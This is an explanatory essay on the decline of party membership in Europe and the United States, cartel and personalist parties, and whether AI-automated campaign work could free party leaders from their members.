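# Political parties, personalist leaders and the automation of campaign work

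## What political parties do and how they lost their mass membership

A political party is an organisation that puts forward candidates for public office under a shared name. Europe's large parties once relied on their members to raise money and win votes. Many of those members are long gone, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now taking over much of that work. It is unclear whether a party that needs few people can still act as a counterweight, meaning an organisation able to impose serious consequences on a ruler who breaks electoral rules or violates rights.

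In a democracy, parties select the candidates, which largely determines the choices voters have. They organise campaigns to find likely supporters, persuade them and get them to the polls. After an election, they staff the legislature with people who have agreed to vote together, and the winners also staff the ministries. The losers form the opposition, which questions ministers, publicises abuses and offers voters a replacement government.

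Parties also link voters to government. Van Biezen and Poguntke (2014), in *The decline of membership-based politics*, contrast direct links with organisational ones. Broadcasts and opinion polls connect leaders with voters directly, but each carries information mostly one way. In a membership organisation, leaders have to negotiate, because a leader who wants a faction's backing must offer its spokespeople policy concessions.

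Members used to help with all of this. They supplied much of the party's income, contributed to its programme, made it visible in towns and villages, and provided its pool of candidates, according to *Going, going, . . . gone?* (van Biezen, Mair and Poguntke, 2012), the standard study of how European parties lost their members.

### The three faces of a party and the main party types

In 1993 the political scientists Richard Katz and Peter Mair proposed that every party has three faces. The party in public office consists of its elected officials, in parliament and in government. The party in central office is the headquarters, with its national executive and paid staff. The party on the ground is the members and their local branches. These groups often want different things. For example, a minister wants room to compromise, while a branch activist wants the government to keep to the programme.

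In the textbook member-run party, branches send delegates to a congress, the congress elects the executive, and the executive holds the members of parliament to the programme. Every stage therefore involves people who do not owe their position to the leader. Some of them are party elites, meaning legislators, ministers, regional leaders and senior officials with standing of their own. Hollowing is a party's loss of the people and bodies that can act independently of its leader, and a shrinking membership is only one form of it.

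Party types differ largely in which face of the party dominates. Before most adults could vote, parties were loose circles of notables, which scholars call cadre parties. Next came mass parties, which built a large dues-paying membership organised in local branches, represented one class or religious community, and worked closely with trade unions or churches. The Italian Communist Party is a classic case, and the Lega Nord, a right-wing party from northern Italy, later copied its tight organisation.

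By the early 1960s many parties were appealing to the whole electorate. Otto Kirchheimer, a German-born political scientist, called these catch-all parties. They loosened their ties to any single class or church, and television let their leaders reach voters without going through local branches. The usual example is West Germany's Christian Democratic Union (CDU), which sought the votes of Catholics and Protestants, workers and employers.

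In 1988, the Italian political scientist Angelo Panebianco described a further change, the rise of what he called the electoral-professional party, in which pollsters, consultants and policy experts do work that volunteers once did. The British Labour Party under Tony Blair is a good example. Parties were giving their members' work to paid specialists decades before AI could do any of it.

The cartel party, a term Katz and Mair introduced in 1995, depends more on state money and resources than on its members. Rival parties share an interest in keeping the subsidies, and a large membership serves mainly to uphold what Katz and Mair called a "legitimizing myth" of party democracy. Germany's established parties receive generous public funding and come close to this type, but German law ties subsidies to what members contribute, so the parties still have a financial reason to recruit.

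A personalist party exists mainly to advance the career of its leader, who dominates it. The Dutch Party for Freedom (PVV) is an extreme case because its leader, Geert Wilders, is its only member. A digital party runs membership, debate and internal votes through an online platform instead of branches. The best-known example is Italy's Five Star Movement, which the comedian Beppe Grillo co-founded. In a short summary of the membership research, Van Biezen cited both the Five Star Movement and the PVV as alternatives to the old form of organisation.

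Real parties rarely match one type exactly. A digital party can also be personalist, and a party can pass through several types while keeping the same name, as the CDU and Labour have.

### How researchers count members

Germany has far more voters than Norway, so the number of party members is a poor measure of how deeply parties reach into each society. Researchers therefore use the membership ratio, often written M/E, which is the number of party members divided by the electorate (everyone entitled to vote).

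The Netherlands offers a simple worked example. Each January a documentation centre at the University of Groningen, the DNPP, asks every party in parliament how many members it has. The 2025 count, which appeared in DNPP's *Ledentallen PvdA en GroenLinks groeien voor het tweede opeenvolgende jaar substantieel* (2025), came to 393,066. The electorate at the most recent parliamentary election, in November 2023, was 13,473,750. So the ratio is

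393,066 ÷ 13,473,750 = 0.029, or 2.9 per cent,

which is about one eligible voter in 34.

Membership figures are uncertain because parties report their own numbers and DNPP cannot audit them. Seven Dutch parties later corrected their figures, which lowered the 2025 total to 390,925. One of the seven, New Social Contract, had already cut its count for the previous year from 9,979 to 8,811, largely because some people who responded to a recruitment drive had never formally joined. Definitions also vary. When calculating subsidies, the Dutch state counts only members who pay at least twelve euros a year and have the right to attend meetings and vote, while a party may also count family and youth members.

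Parties have reasons to exaggerate their membership, but researchers sometimes have no figures for small parties, which lowers the total. Van Biezen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the net effect. They checked the parties' figures against the European Social Survey, which in 2008 asked people in 23 of their 27 countries whether they belonged to a party. The two sources had a correlation of 0.81 across countries (1 would be a perfect match), falling to 0.70 without Cyprus, an outlier. That is good enough for comparing countries and decades, but not for deciding which of two similarly sized parties is larger.

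### The decline since 1980

In the 27 European democracies that van Biezen and colleagues examined, an average of 4.7 per cent of the electorate belonged to a party at the end of the 2000s, from 17.3 per cent in Austria to 0.7 per cent in Latvia. In the early 1960s the average was almost 15 per cent, though that figure covers only ten countries.

The changes since 1980 are easier to interpret because they cover the same countries throughout. In the 13 long-established democracies, the average ratio fell by nearly five percentage points and the number of members nearly halved. Each country lost at least a quarter of its members. The table gives some of the figures that van Biezen and colleagues collected.

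| Country and years | Members at start | Members at end | Ratio at start | Ratio at end | Change in members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 1980–2008 | 1,693,156 | 534,664 | 4.1% | 1.2% | −68% |
| Norway, 1980–2008 | 460,913 | 172,359 | 15.4% | 5.0% | −63% |
| France, 1978–2009 | 1,737,347 | 813,559 | 5.1% | 1.9% | −53% |
| Italy, 1980–2007 | 4,073,927 | 2,623,304 | 9.7% | 5.6% | −36% |
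| Netherlands, 1980–2009 | 430,928 | 304,469 | 4.3% | 2.5% | −29% |
| Germany, 1980–2007 | 1,955,140 | 1,423,284 | 4.5% | 2.3% | −27% |
| Spain, 1980–2008 | 322,545 | 1,530,803 | 1.2% | 4.4% | +375% |

The German row understates the fall, since the 1980 figure covers only West Germany. Spain and Greece are the exceptions. Both had left dictatorship only a few years before 1980, and their parties started with almost no members.

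Van Haute, in *Party membership in Europe*, gives three reasons why the fall in membership may overstate the retreat from parties. Most long series begin in 1945, when membership was unusually high, so part of the later fall may be a return to normal. Parties also keep more accurate lists now, removing names they would once have left on. Finally, national totals often reflect steep losses in a few big parties. Between 1990 and 2010, the British Conservatives lost 84 per cent of their members and the Danish Conservatives 66 per cent.

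The point about 1945 has less force against a comparison that starts in 1980. Cleaner lists surely explain some of the drop. The Dutch Christian Democrats attributed part of their 11.8 per cent loss in 2024 to a thorough clean-up of their records. But tidier records probably cannot explain the loss of two in three British members. The parties that shrank most were social democratic, conservative and Christian democratic, the old mass parties that had the most members to lose.

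Many of the members who remained did little, and in Denmark six out of seven were inactive. Members were also older, better off and more likely to be men than the average citizen, and in several countries they were more likely to work for the state. Van Biezen and colleagues suggested that members might now form "the outer ring of an extended political class" rather than a part of civil society. Trade unions and churches, the mass parties' old allies, had been losing members too, so parties could not easily rely on them for supporters.

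Researchers disagree about what the loss of members means for a party's strength. Van Biezen and colleagues concluded that membership had fallen so low that it might no longer be a useful measure of a party organisation's capacity, and they noted that many parties seemed unconcerned. Van Haute thinks the decline should worry parties, because members still do more of the demanding campaign work than registered supporters or online followers do, and they recruit those supporters through everyday contact. Parties that lose members hire more staff, spend more money, rely more on state subsidies and lose touch with local areas. The two views are largely compatible, since a party can replace its members and keep winning elections, but the replacements cost money and make the party dependent on whoever provides it.

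### The newest counts

Since then, several of the old mass parties have continued to shrink, while some of their challengers have grown very fast.

In Britain, Labour has been losing members while the Greens have gained them. Labour ended 2025 with 264,754 members, down from 333,235 a year earlier, according to LabourList's *Labour membership drops by more than a fifth in 2025* (2026). That was its lowest figure for a decade, and its income from membership fees fell by almost 17 per cent. LabourList's editor, Emma Burnell, wrote that activists across the country had seen far fewer people out canvassing at the 2026 elections. Labour's membership is still well above its 2008 level of 166,000. The Greens had about 8,000 members in 2008 and reported 186,441 at the end of 2025. Reform UK, the right-wing populist party, claimed more than 270,000 in August 2026, which would be more than Labour had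 at the end of 2025, but its published accounts give no membership figure to check the claim against.

The encyclopedia article *Political party affiliation in the United Kingdom* puts the total membership of British parties at about 1.25 million in March 2026, or 2.6 per cent of the electorate. Even if the true number is somewhat lower, that share has probably doubled or nearly doubled since 2008, though it remains far below the 4.1 per cent of 1980.

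Germany's three governing parties all shrank in 2025. osna.fm's *CDU, CSU, SPD Each Down 2‑3% Amid Political Shift* (2026), which relays figures from the newspaper *Tagesspiegel*, puts the CDU at 356,769 members at the end of the year, the Social Democrats (SPD) at 348,451 and the CDU's Bavarian sister party, the CSU, at about 122,000. The CDU gained about 1,100 members in 2024 but lost about 7,400 in 2025. In 2007, the CDU and SPD each had more than 530,000 members. Any growth in the German total in 2025 therefore came from parties outside the government.

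The Dutch recovery is broader. DNPP's *Forse toename van het aantal leden van politieke partijen in 2025* (2026) reports that party membership rose by 14.6 per cent during 2025, to 448,100 on 1 January 2026. That is more than in 1980, but the electorate has grown by more than three million since then, so membership equals 3.3 per cent of it, compared with 4.3 per cent in 1980. The total also counts some people twice. Labour (PvdA) and GreenLeft, which are preparing to merge, each grew by about a third, helped by a campaign urging people to join both. The merger will eliminate those double memberships.

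These gains may not last. DNPP observes that Dutch parties tend to gain members in election years, when the media pay them more attention. New Social Contract, which first entered parliament in 2023, lost 68 per cent of its members in 2025. Some growing parties may be more durable, and Van Haute reports that some scholars now call populist radical right parties the new mass parties. Green parties have also grown across Europe, though from a low base. In 2017 and 2018 the average Green party enrolled 0.10 per cent of its country's electorate, compared with 0.61 per cent for the average social democratic party.

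### Why raw numbers are a poor measure of strength

Parties with more members tend to do better in elections, but the link is loose. In a chapter of Hefele and Muzergues's *Party Membership in Contemporary Europe* (2026), the Dutch economist Arjen Siegmann compared party membership with seats won in Dutch national elections from 1994 to 2023, and found that membership accounted for about a third of the variation in seats. In 2023, Wilders's PVV won the most seats with only one member, while Forum for Democracy, the party with the most members, won three seats.

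In the late 2000s, party members made up about 3.0 per cent of the electorate in the post-communist democracies of Central and Eastern Europe, against 5.6 per cent in Western and Southern Europe. The eastern parties formed after communism fell, when television and state funding were already available, so they had little need to build branches first. In another chapter of the same volume, Mantas Adomėnas, a Lithuanian scholar and former politician, describes most of them as small organisations centred on a leader.

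A party with few members may be weak, or it may have a strong leader who has no use for them. Some older Czech parties are small because people left. ANO, the party of the billionaire Andrej Babiš, is small because its leadership limits membership to keep control, and Babiš still became prime minister. Bulgaria's GERB vets applicants strictly, so its members are fewer but more loyal. Slovakia's Smer has lost members but still controls patronage networks in some regions.

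The data for the region are also rough. Adomėnas gives inconsistent figures for Poland, putting membership of all parties at between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the population but membership of Law and Justice alone at about 1.6 per cent of the electorate.

Party membership is high in the Western Balkans, but the figures overstate members' commitment. The ruling Serbian Progressive Party reportedly has more than 700,000 members, over a tenth of registered voters. Estimates for Bosnia and Herzegovina put party members at around 17 per cent of the electorate, level with Austria for the highest share in Europe. In Hefele and Muzergues's volume, the political scientist Teona Lavrelashvili attributes much of this to clientelism, the exchange of jobs and favours for political loyalty. People join to get public-sector jobs or building permits. In a survey in North Macedonia, nearly 78 per cent of respondents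 believed that party affiliation was a key criterion for public employment. In Albania, parties press public employees to canvass before elections.

Members of this kind campaign and give a ruling party enormous reach, but they are badly placed to restrain it because a member who defies the leader may lose a salary. Moldova's governing Party of Action and Solidarity, by contrast, reported 12,602 members, fewer than the rival Socialists, but Lavrelashvili credits it with choosing candidates on merit, enforcing term limits and requiring asset declarations.

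## The argument that AI would free party leaders from their members

Members who owe their jobs to a ruling party, as many do in the Western Balkans, work for its leader but can rarely afford to defy him. Other members are freer to object, and leaders have had to listen because they needed the help. The worry about AI is that leaders will stop needing it. The argument has five premises:

1. Party leaders need members, volunteers, staff and local notables (mayors, business owners and other well-known residents) for labour, money and local knowledge.
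2. Because leaders need these people, they have to give them a say, and a threat to leave carries weight.
3. AI can do much of the same work cheaply, and headquarters can control it.
4. The threat to leave therefore loses its force.
5. A party without independent people will not resist its leader or defend anyone's rights against him.

If all five premises are true, the party stops acting as a check on its leader. The fourth premise follows fairly directly from the first three. The fifth is a separate claim about what independent people do with their influence, and it could be false even if AI did every campaign job.

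### How being needed gives members influence

The second premise draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which describes two ways people can respond when a firm or organisation they rely on gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. A party member who dislikes a new policy can resign or can argue against it at a branch meeting. That argument is more persuasive if the leader thinks resignations will follow.

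*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder 2017) turns Hirschman's informal argument into a formal game between a government and a citizen. Applying the game to a party leader and the party's members is an inference, but the game requires only that one side can take something away and the other can leave.

Suppose a leader has taken away the members' vote on who stands for parliament, and give that vote a value of 1. The members can accept the loss, leave or protest. What happens depends on three quantities:

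- E is what members gain by leaving, on a scale where quietly accepting the loss is worth 0.
- L is what the members' continued loyalty is worth to the leader.
- c is what a protest costs the members in time, effort or punishment.

Solving the game starts with the last move. If the leader ignores a protest, the members will leave only if E is greater than 0. A leader who knows they will stay has no reason to restore the vote. If the leader expects them to leave, restoring the vote keeps the members and is worth L, while refusing keeps the power over candidates and is worth 1, so the leader backs down only if L is greater than 1. Members who can foresee these choices will protest only if winning, which is worth 1 − c to them, is at least as good as leaving without a protest.

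Members therefore have leverage over a leader only if they have a better option elsewhere and the leader depends on them. A public employee in Serbia's ruling party may be very useful to the leader but cannot credibly threaten to quit. If AI can do a volunteer's work, the volunteer is still free to quit, but the leader loses little when that happens.

AI affects the model through L, the value of members' loyalty to the leader. If L is 1.5, all of it from campaign work, and AI takes over 80 per cent of that work, L falls to 0.3, and a leader who would have backed down now ignores the protest. But loyalty can also be valuable for other reasons. Clark and colleagues include votes and legitimacy, and for a party one could add membership fees and a supply of candidates. If campaign work accounts for only 0.4 of the 1.5, automating all of it leaves L at 1.1, and the leader still gives way.

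The history of East Germany shows why both conditions matter. The Berlin Wall closed off its citizens' way out in 1961, and for decades they appeared loyal. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, leaving became possible again, and large protests followed in Leipzig and East Berlin. The regime gave in and opened the Wall, which showed that it had needed its citizens all along. Observers had thought otherwise because those citizens could not leave.

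Parties are easy to misread in the same way, because a party with powerful members can look as calm as one with powerless members. In a longer version of the game, the leader first decides whether to take away the members' vote. A leader who depends on members who could leave never takes it, so the members never have to protest. If AI does weaken members, open revolts may therefore be a poor sign of it. A better sign would be leaders starting to take away members' powers, after which those with good alternatives left and the rest put up with it. Some members might also protest and fail because they had not realised how little the leader still needed them.

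### A worked example, and how it can reverse

In an invented example, a party leads its rival by 1 percentage point, and a walkout by all its volunteers would reduce its margin by 2 points. The volunteers can therefore turn a win into a 1-point defeat, so the leader has to take them seriously.

Now suppose AI does 80 per cent of the volunteers' work, and the harm from a walkout is proportional to the share of work that people still do. The walkout reduces the party's lead by 20 per cent of 2 points, or 0.4. The party wins by 0.6 points without its volunteers.

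| Share of the work done by AI | Cost of a walkout | Result after a walkout |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 points | Loses by 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 point | Tie |
| 80% | 0.4 points | Wins by 0.6 |
| 95% | 0.1 points | Wins by 0.9 |

In this race, the volunteers' threat to walk out fails if AI can do more than half of their work. Volunteers keep more power in closer races. If the party leads by only 0.3 points, a walkout that takes 0.4 points off its lead still loses it the seat, and AI would have to do more than 85 per cent of the work before the leader was safe. A party that contests hundreds of seats will usually have a few as close as that, so even a much weaker volunteer force could make it lose some of them.

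The result in this example comes mostly from the proportional assumption, which may well be wrong because campaign tasks often depend on one another. AI might pick out the likely supporters, write what to tell them and plan the route, while a person still has to knock on the door. If voters respond only to the person, the other 80 per cent of the work achieves nothing without the remaining 20 per cent, and a walkout again loses the party the full 2 points. The loss could even rise to 3 points if better lists and messages raise the value of the whole canvassing operation from 2 points to 3.

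Bottlenecks also change who has influence. Suppose the party now needs 200 volunteers to get the same 2 points that used to take 1,000. Each volunteer is now responsible for 0.01 points instead of 0.002. But the leader has fewer people to satisfy, and it is easier to find 200 loyalists, or to pay 200 canvassers, than to replace 1,000 unpaid members. The remaining volunteers can still threaten defeat as a group, but the 800 who are no longer needed have lost their leverage.

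Whether the proportional or the bottleneck example is more accurate depends on the task. *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2026), a chapter on campaigns, elections and social movements, uses a method from labour economics to sort political work into tasks that AI can take over, tasks it can help people do and tasks it does not affect. The proportional example assumes that AI takes over tasks and that the rest of the campaign continues without the people who did them. The bottleneck example fits better where AI makes the remaining people more productive.

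AI may even take over talking to friends and neighbours, a task for which a party would seem to need its members. *AI and Voter Engagement*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes a hypothetical supporter who lets an AI assistant ask friends to donate or volunteer. The assistant could draw on years of emails with each friend to write an appeal that sounds like the supporter. The campaign would still need the supporter's permission and friendships, but not an evening of their time. People may be more willing to give that permission than to canvass, so the party would have more people to choose from if some refused.

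A bottleneck may also be temporary. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence without a sudden AI takeover, includes a simple model of wages as AI takes over more tasks. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If volunteers' influence followed the same path, it would peak partway through automation, and a researcher who studied parties at that point would wrongly conclude that AI had strengthened members. The model is about wages across an economy, so applying it to party volunteers is also an inference.

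### Which parts have support

There is good historical evidence that party leaders once needed their members. It is less clear whether they still do, because many parties now rely on paid staff and state subsidies instead.

*AI and the Party* (Yardimci-Geyikci, Correa and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct source on the effects of AI inside parties. It applies Katz and Mair's three faces to the use of AI in campaigning, policymaking, contact with members and internal management. It argues that AI brings new tendencies towards centralisation, personalisation and automation, which are roughly the tendencies the argument depends on. But it also finds that AI is not yet changing parties uniformly, and that its use is contested and depends on each country's politics and institutions. The paper proposes a research agenda, so it is better evidence that the risk is plausible than that leaders have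 already gained power.

The claim that headquarters will control the AI is especially open to doubt. In *Rethinking Evolutionary Typologies of Party Organization*, Sandri, Barberà and Malý report that researchers are divided over disintermediation, the removal of the layers between leaders and citizens, because some new parties use digital tools for control from the top while others try to let members deliberate and decide. Cheap software does not determine which approach a party will choose. Someone has to decide who may use the voter database, and a branch with its own access to the tools could become less dependent on headquarters.

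The fullest defence of the idea that rulers listen less to people they need less comes from work on states. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence may give citizens more control than elections do, though it is less visible. Their best existing example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income, so it needs little tax from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the social elite. AI could put many more governments in that position if it produced most of the wealth and did most of the policing and administration.

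*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a 2026 essay on an internet forum, makes a similar case. It is less concerned with deepfakes and bots than with surveillance, production and armies that need few people. It counts parties, along with civil society and the rule of law, as part of a "protective belt" around democracy. The essay argues that these institutions grew strong in industrial societies, where workers and soldiers had leverage because they could refuse to work or fight, and that they may not function the same way once that changes. It does not examine campaign work, and Kulveit and colleagues do not build their case on parties.

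It is reasonable to extend the argument from states to parties, but the two differ in important ways. An unhappy party member can resign in a few minutes, which a citizen unhappy with the state usually cannot do. A party leader also has to win votes from the public, which automated canvassing alone cannot supply, so a leader might become independent of the members while still depending heavily on voters. The general argument is also disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in Kulveit and colleagues' account and in a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh.

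The final premise, that a party without independent people will not stand up to its leader, has the least direct support. Kulveit and colleagues offer some support in an observation about officials. Human staff sometimes build their own power bases or refuse orders out of conviction, but AI systems do not, as long as their users control them. If a leader wanted to send voters in an opposition district the wrong polling date, a human team would have to include people willing to write the message, select the recipients and send it, and any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. Using an AI system under the leader's control could involve far fewer people.

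However, people who could object to a leader may not do so. Members may be more extreme than the leader, or may care more about beating the other party than about fair rules. Clark and colleagues argue similarly that people with leverage over a government can use it to demand an unfair advantage, so it is not always good for the government to respond to them. Legislators may also resist a leader without much help from members, and courts and civil society groups can defend rights without a party. The premise is more plausible if it claims only that losing independent people removes one of the ways a leader might be stopped.

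### The objection that members never controlled their leaders

The German-born sociologist Robert Michels argued in his 1911 book *Political Parties* that party members had very little influence. If he was right, AI would have little to take away from them. In the extracts published as *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1970), he studied socialist parties and trade unions, which were supposed to be the most democratic organisations of their time, and concluded that every large organisation ends up under the control of a few people.

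Michels argued that ten thousand members cannot meet regularly and debate every decision, so they choose delegates. As the work gets more complicated, the delegates become full-time professionals who know the law, the finances and the parliamentary rules. Ordinary members have jobs and cannot keep up. They still receive reports and elect committees, but their control becomes "purely fictitious". The leaders are by then very hard to replace, and he thought this was their main source of power.

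Party leaders have strengthened their hand against members by resigning or threatening to resign. In 1864, when a colleague proposed a change to the rules of the General Association of German Workers, its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, told the members he would leave unless they protected him from such friction. They expelled the colleague. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 Italian socialist deputies gave up their seats in a dispute with the party's rank and file over the general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them, which strengthened the deputies' position.

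These stories weaken the claim that members were in charge of the mass party. They weaken the argument about AI less, because it requires only that members could impose some limits on leaders. Lassalle's threat to leave worked because the members needed him more than he needed any one critic. Members can use the same threat when they are hard to replace. A leader could do without one troublesome activist, but before television and paid consultants it was very difficult to do without thousands of unpaid ones. Michels documents leaders' leverage over members in detail but says much less about what leaders avoided doing for fear of losing members, a kind of influence that leaves few traces, as the game above shows.

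Michels also described rule by a group. His oligarchs were deputies, editors, union officials and committee members, many of whom had followings of their own and could block one another. Such a party can restrain its leader even if ordinary members have no say. The bigger danger from AI may therefore be to these elites and their staff. If a leader can get research, speeches and voter contact without the regional organisations, regional leaders have less to bargain with. Control of the party could then pass from several people to one, a risk that Michels's theory gives little reason to dismiss.

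His objection limits the argument. In a party whose members already had no influence, automating their work would make little difference to who is in charge. The argument is strongest for parties where members or party elites can still resist the leader.

### The objection that leaders would depend on technology companies instead

A leader who replaces volunteers with AI still needs someone to supply the models, computing power and voter data. *Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier version of this dependence in campaigns up to 2017. Microtargeting, which uses personal data to send different political messages to different voters, brought in new intermediaries, including data brokers, consultancies and social media platforms. Some platforms had a near-monopoly and could dictate prices and conditions to parties.

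Outside firms could also turn a party away. The American digital strategy firm Blue State Digital worked for the Dutch Green party but said it would never work for a certain other Dutch party. A party that relied on a single firm would be in serious trouble if the firm refused its business in the middle of a campaign. Outside experts and data can also be too expensive for small and new parties.

Under the exit and voice model, a major AI company could have more influence over a leader than volunteers ever had, because the leader needs its product and the company has many other customers. Clark and colleagues make the same point about owners of capital, who often get what they want from governments without saying much, because they can invest elsewhere. They suggest this was one reason the US government rescued the banks faster than the carmakers in 2008.

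The argument is wrong if it means that AI would leave leaders dependent on nobody, since they would depend on the companies that supply it. But the argument was mainly about members, and they would still lose influence to these companies. A branch activist may want a say over candidates or a promise kept, whereas a supplier mostly wants to be paid and to avoid unfavourable regulation. Suppliers also do not vote at party congresses or stand for the leadership. A company might refuse to help a party deceive voters, which would be a real restraint, but the decision would be made by executives whom neither members nor voters chose.

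Competition among suppliers largely determines how strong this dependence is. A party that can switch suppliers, or run a model on its own computers, is much harder to pressure than one tied to a single platform or voter database. A governing party can also offer a company public contracts or threaten it with new rules. The company may then need the leader more than the reverse, which makes it least likely to refuse requests from the politicians who are in a position to violate people's rights.

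## The argument that parties were hollow before AI

One argument against the worry about AI is that most party leaders had stopped depending on their members decades before it arrived. Television, paid consultants and state subsidies replaced much of what members had provided, and fewer people joined because class and church ties weakened. If this is right, AI is automating work that members had mostly stopped doing, and it cannot take away influence they had already lost.

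People who hold this view can accept that members once had leverage because leaders needed them, but they think members lost it before AI. In terms of the exit and voice model, they would say that members' loyalty was already worth little to leaders by the 1990s, so keeping AI out of campaigns would do little to restore its value.

### How state money replaced members

The best-known explanation for hollow parties is the cartel party. In *Changing Models of Party Organization and Party Democracy*, Katz and Mair (1995) argue that people who wanted change increasingly preferred single-issue groups and local campaigns to parties, and that party membership did not keep pace with the growth of electorates or the cost of campaigning. In their account, parties therefore needed another source of income. Because parties write the laws, they were able to vote themselves public subsidies. They also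 set the rules for access to radio and television.

State subsidies often depend on a party's votes or seats at the last election, which favours existing parties over new ones. A party that relies on subsidies could lose its income when it loses an election, whereas a mass party could still collect its members' fees. Rivals therefore have good reason to protect one another, since they can all receive subsidies even though only one side can get its policy. In the arrangement that Katz and Mair called a cartel, the winners share money and public appointments with the losers. In Ireland and Britain, the opposition even received larger subsidies than the governing parties.

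State funding can reduce members' leverage over a party's leader, as an invented example shows. A party has 100,000 members who each pay 50 euros a year, and it has no other income. If a fifth of them resign in protest at the leader's actions, the party loses a fifth of its budget. If the party also receives 15 million euros a year from the state, the same resignations cost it 1 million euros out of 20 million, or 5 per cent, and the leader can more easily ignore them.

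Cartel parties often give members more formal rights, such as a postal vote to choose the leader. But members use these rights individually at home, instead of through delegates who meet, argue and organise. Germany's Social Democrats, for example, asked their members to approve coalition agreements in 2013, 2018 and 2025. The members could only accept or reject a finished deal, and they accepted all three. A leader can answer a rebellious branch by appealing directly to the whole membership. Local organisations are left fairly free to run local affairs in return for staying out of national ones. Katz and Mair could already imagine a party that ran everything from one headquarters and simply sorted its mailing list by town when it needed local candidates.

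The table summarises how they thought parties had moved from society towards the state.

| | Mass party | Catch-all party | Cartel party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main income | Members' fees | Many kinds of contribution | State subsidies |
| Campaign work | Mostly labour | Labour and money | Mostly money |
| Members and leaders | Leaders answer to members, at least in theory | Members cheer leaders on | Each largely leaves the other alone |
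| Position | Part of society | Broker between society and the state | Part of the state |

Katz and Mair thought the process was still at an early stage in 1995. They expected it to go furthest in countries with generous subsidies and a habit of cooperation between parties, such as Austria, Germany and the Nordic countries, and least far in Britain. They also rejected the idea that parties were in decline, because parties had lost members but gained money and a secure place in the state.

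In later work, Katz and Mair concluded that power had shifted among the three faces of the party, and that the party in public office had become the most powerful. That face includes the leader's colleagues, some of whom may be able to remove the leader even when ordinary members cannot. Conservative MPs forced out Margaret Thatcher in 1990 under rules that gave ordinary members no vote. The cartel mechanism explains how leaders escaped control by ordinary members, but not how some also escaped control by their colleagues.

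### Mair's void between parties and voters

Mair (2006) later argued in *Ruling the Void* that politicians and citizens were withdrawing from each other. He described elites retreating from mass politics while voters abstained, which left a governing class without legitimacy and parties that were appendages of the state. After he died in 2011, an editor assembled his unfinished book of the same name from draft chapters and papers. In it, Mair (2013) concluded that the age of party democracy had passed and that the gap between citizens and leaders was fuelling populist movements. The book draws mainly on Europe, especially the European Union. Tribune's *How the Centre Killed Democracy* (2024) describes it as already somewhat dated when it appeared.

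Distrust of parties is also older than AI. According to *The failure of mainstream parties and the impact of new challenger parties*, a study of France, Italy and Spain, hostility to parties has been growing across the advanced Western democracies since the late 1980s, before the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

Katz and Mair predicted that a cartel of parties would create its own opponents. By keeping newcomers out, the established parties gave them a popular complaint, that the old parties were colluding against everyone else's interests. Some of the newcomers were parties that a single leader controlled completely.

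### Hollow parties in the United States

American parties never had a dues-paying mass membership like Europe's, and they do not depend on state subsidies. Private donors and outside groups matter more in the American case. The fullest account is Schlozman and Rosenfeld's *The Hollow Parties* (2024), a history of American parties since the founding.

Schlozman and Rosenfeld call the parties hollow because "weak" would be misleading. Most Americans vote according to their party loyalty, and party leaders in Congress have strong control over their members. Between the voters and Congress, however, the party organisations do little except raise money. Their earlier paper, *Party Blobs and Partisan Visions*, uses "the Blob" for everything that now fills that space. It includes donors, issue groups with few or no real members, talk-show hosts, think tanks, consultants, and super PACs, which can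 spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Each has its own aims, and nobody is in charge. According to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the parties have lost several functions to these groups, including mobilising voters, raising money and setting the agenda.

They describe how campaigns had revived door-to-door canvassing but ran it from the top down. Staff from elsewhere coordinated it using lists from algorithms nobody on the ground could see, and the offices closed the morning after the election. If AI writes better lists for such a campaign, the local party loses very little, because it was hardly involved.

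According to Sides's review, *Party People*, the book places the turning point in the 1970s, when economic growth faltered, advocacy groups multiplied and new campaign finance rules scattered power. Democrats then became "listless", and their presidents showed little interest in building up the party. Reason's *Hollow Major Parties Preside Over a Politics of 'Fear and Loathing'* notes that Barack Obama raised money mostly through his own groups, which helped leave the party's national committee in debt. Republicans became "ruthless", and outside groups did much of their organising in the states. In 2016, Republican leaders failed to unite against Donald Trump, whom few of them would have chosen, and in 2020 the party pledged to support him instead of writing a new platform.

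*The Republican Party exemplifies a trend affecting all Western democracies*, a 2026 opinion essay in The Salt Lake Tribune, begins its explanation of Trump's dominance with the decline of traditional parties, whereas many explanations begin with his character.

The obvious counterexample is the summer of 2024, when senior Democrats persuaded President Joe Biden to give up the nomination and quickly united behind Kamala Harris. That August, in the interview *Are American parties reviving or hollow?*, Grossmann (2024) asked Rosenfeld and Schlozman whether this disproved their argument. Rosenfeld replied that the party had few formal means of making the change, and that individual Democrats were afraid to speak first. Schlozman thought the success depended heavily on Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, and that the standard for calling a party strong had fallen very low.

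They are probably right that the episode was improvised, but it still worked, even against a sitting president. A few people with standing of their own did what the party's formal bodies could not. A hollow party can therefore still have some ability to restrain its leader, but that ability depends on a few party elites, whom a leader may find easier to replace than a whole organisation.

Hollowing may also be reversible. Schlozman and Rosenfeld's favourite example is the Nevada Democratic Party, where Senator Harry Reid and his allies paid for permanent staff and recruited candidates. Sides doubts that strong local parties would solve every problem, noting that local Republican leaders have often been more extreme than national ones.

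### Leader-owned parties that did not need AI

Silvio Berlusconi, who owned Italy's main private television channels, launched Forza Italia in January 1994, after corruption scandals had wrecked the old governing parties. He announced his candidacy in a recorded television message. Managers from Publitalia, his advertising company, picked and trained many of the candidates, and pollsters tested the party's messages. Local clubs supported the party but did not run it. In March, Forza Italia won 21 per cent of the vote, more than any other party, and Berlusconi became prime minister.

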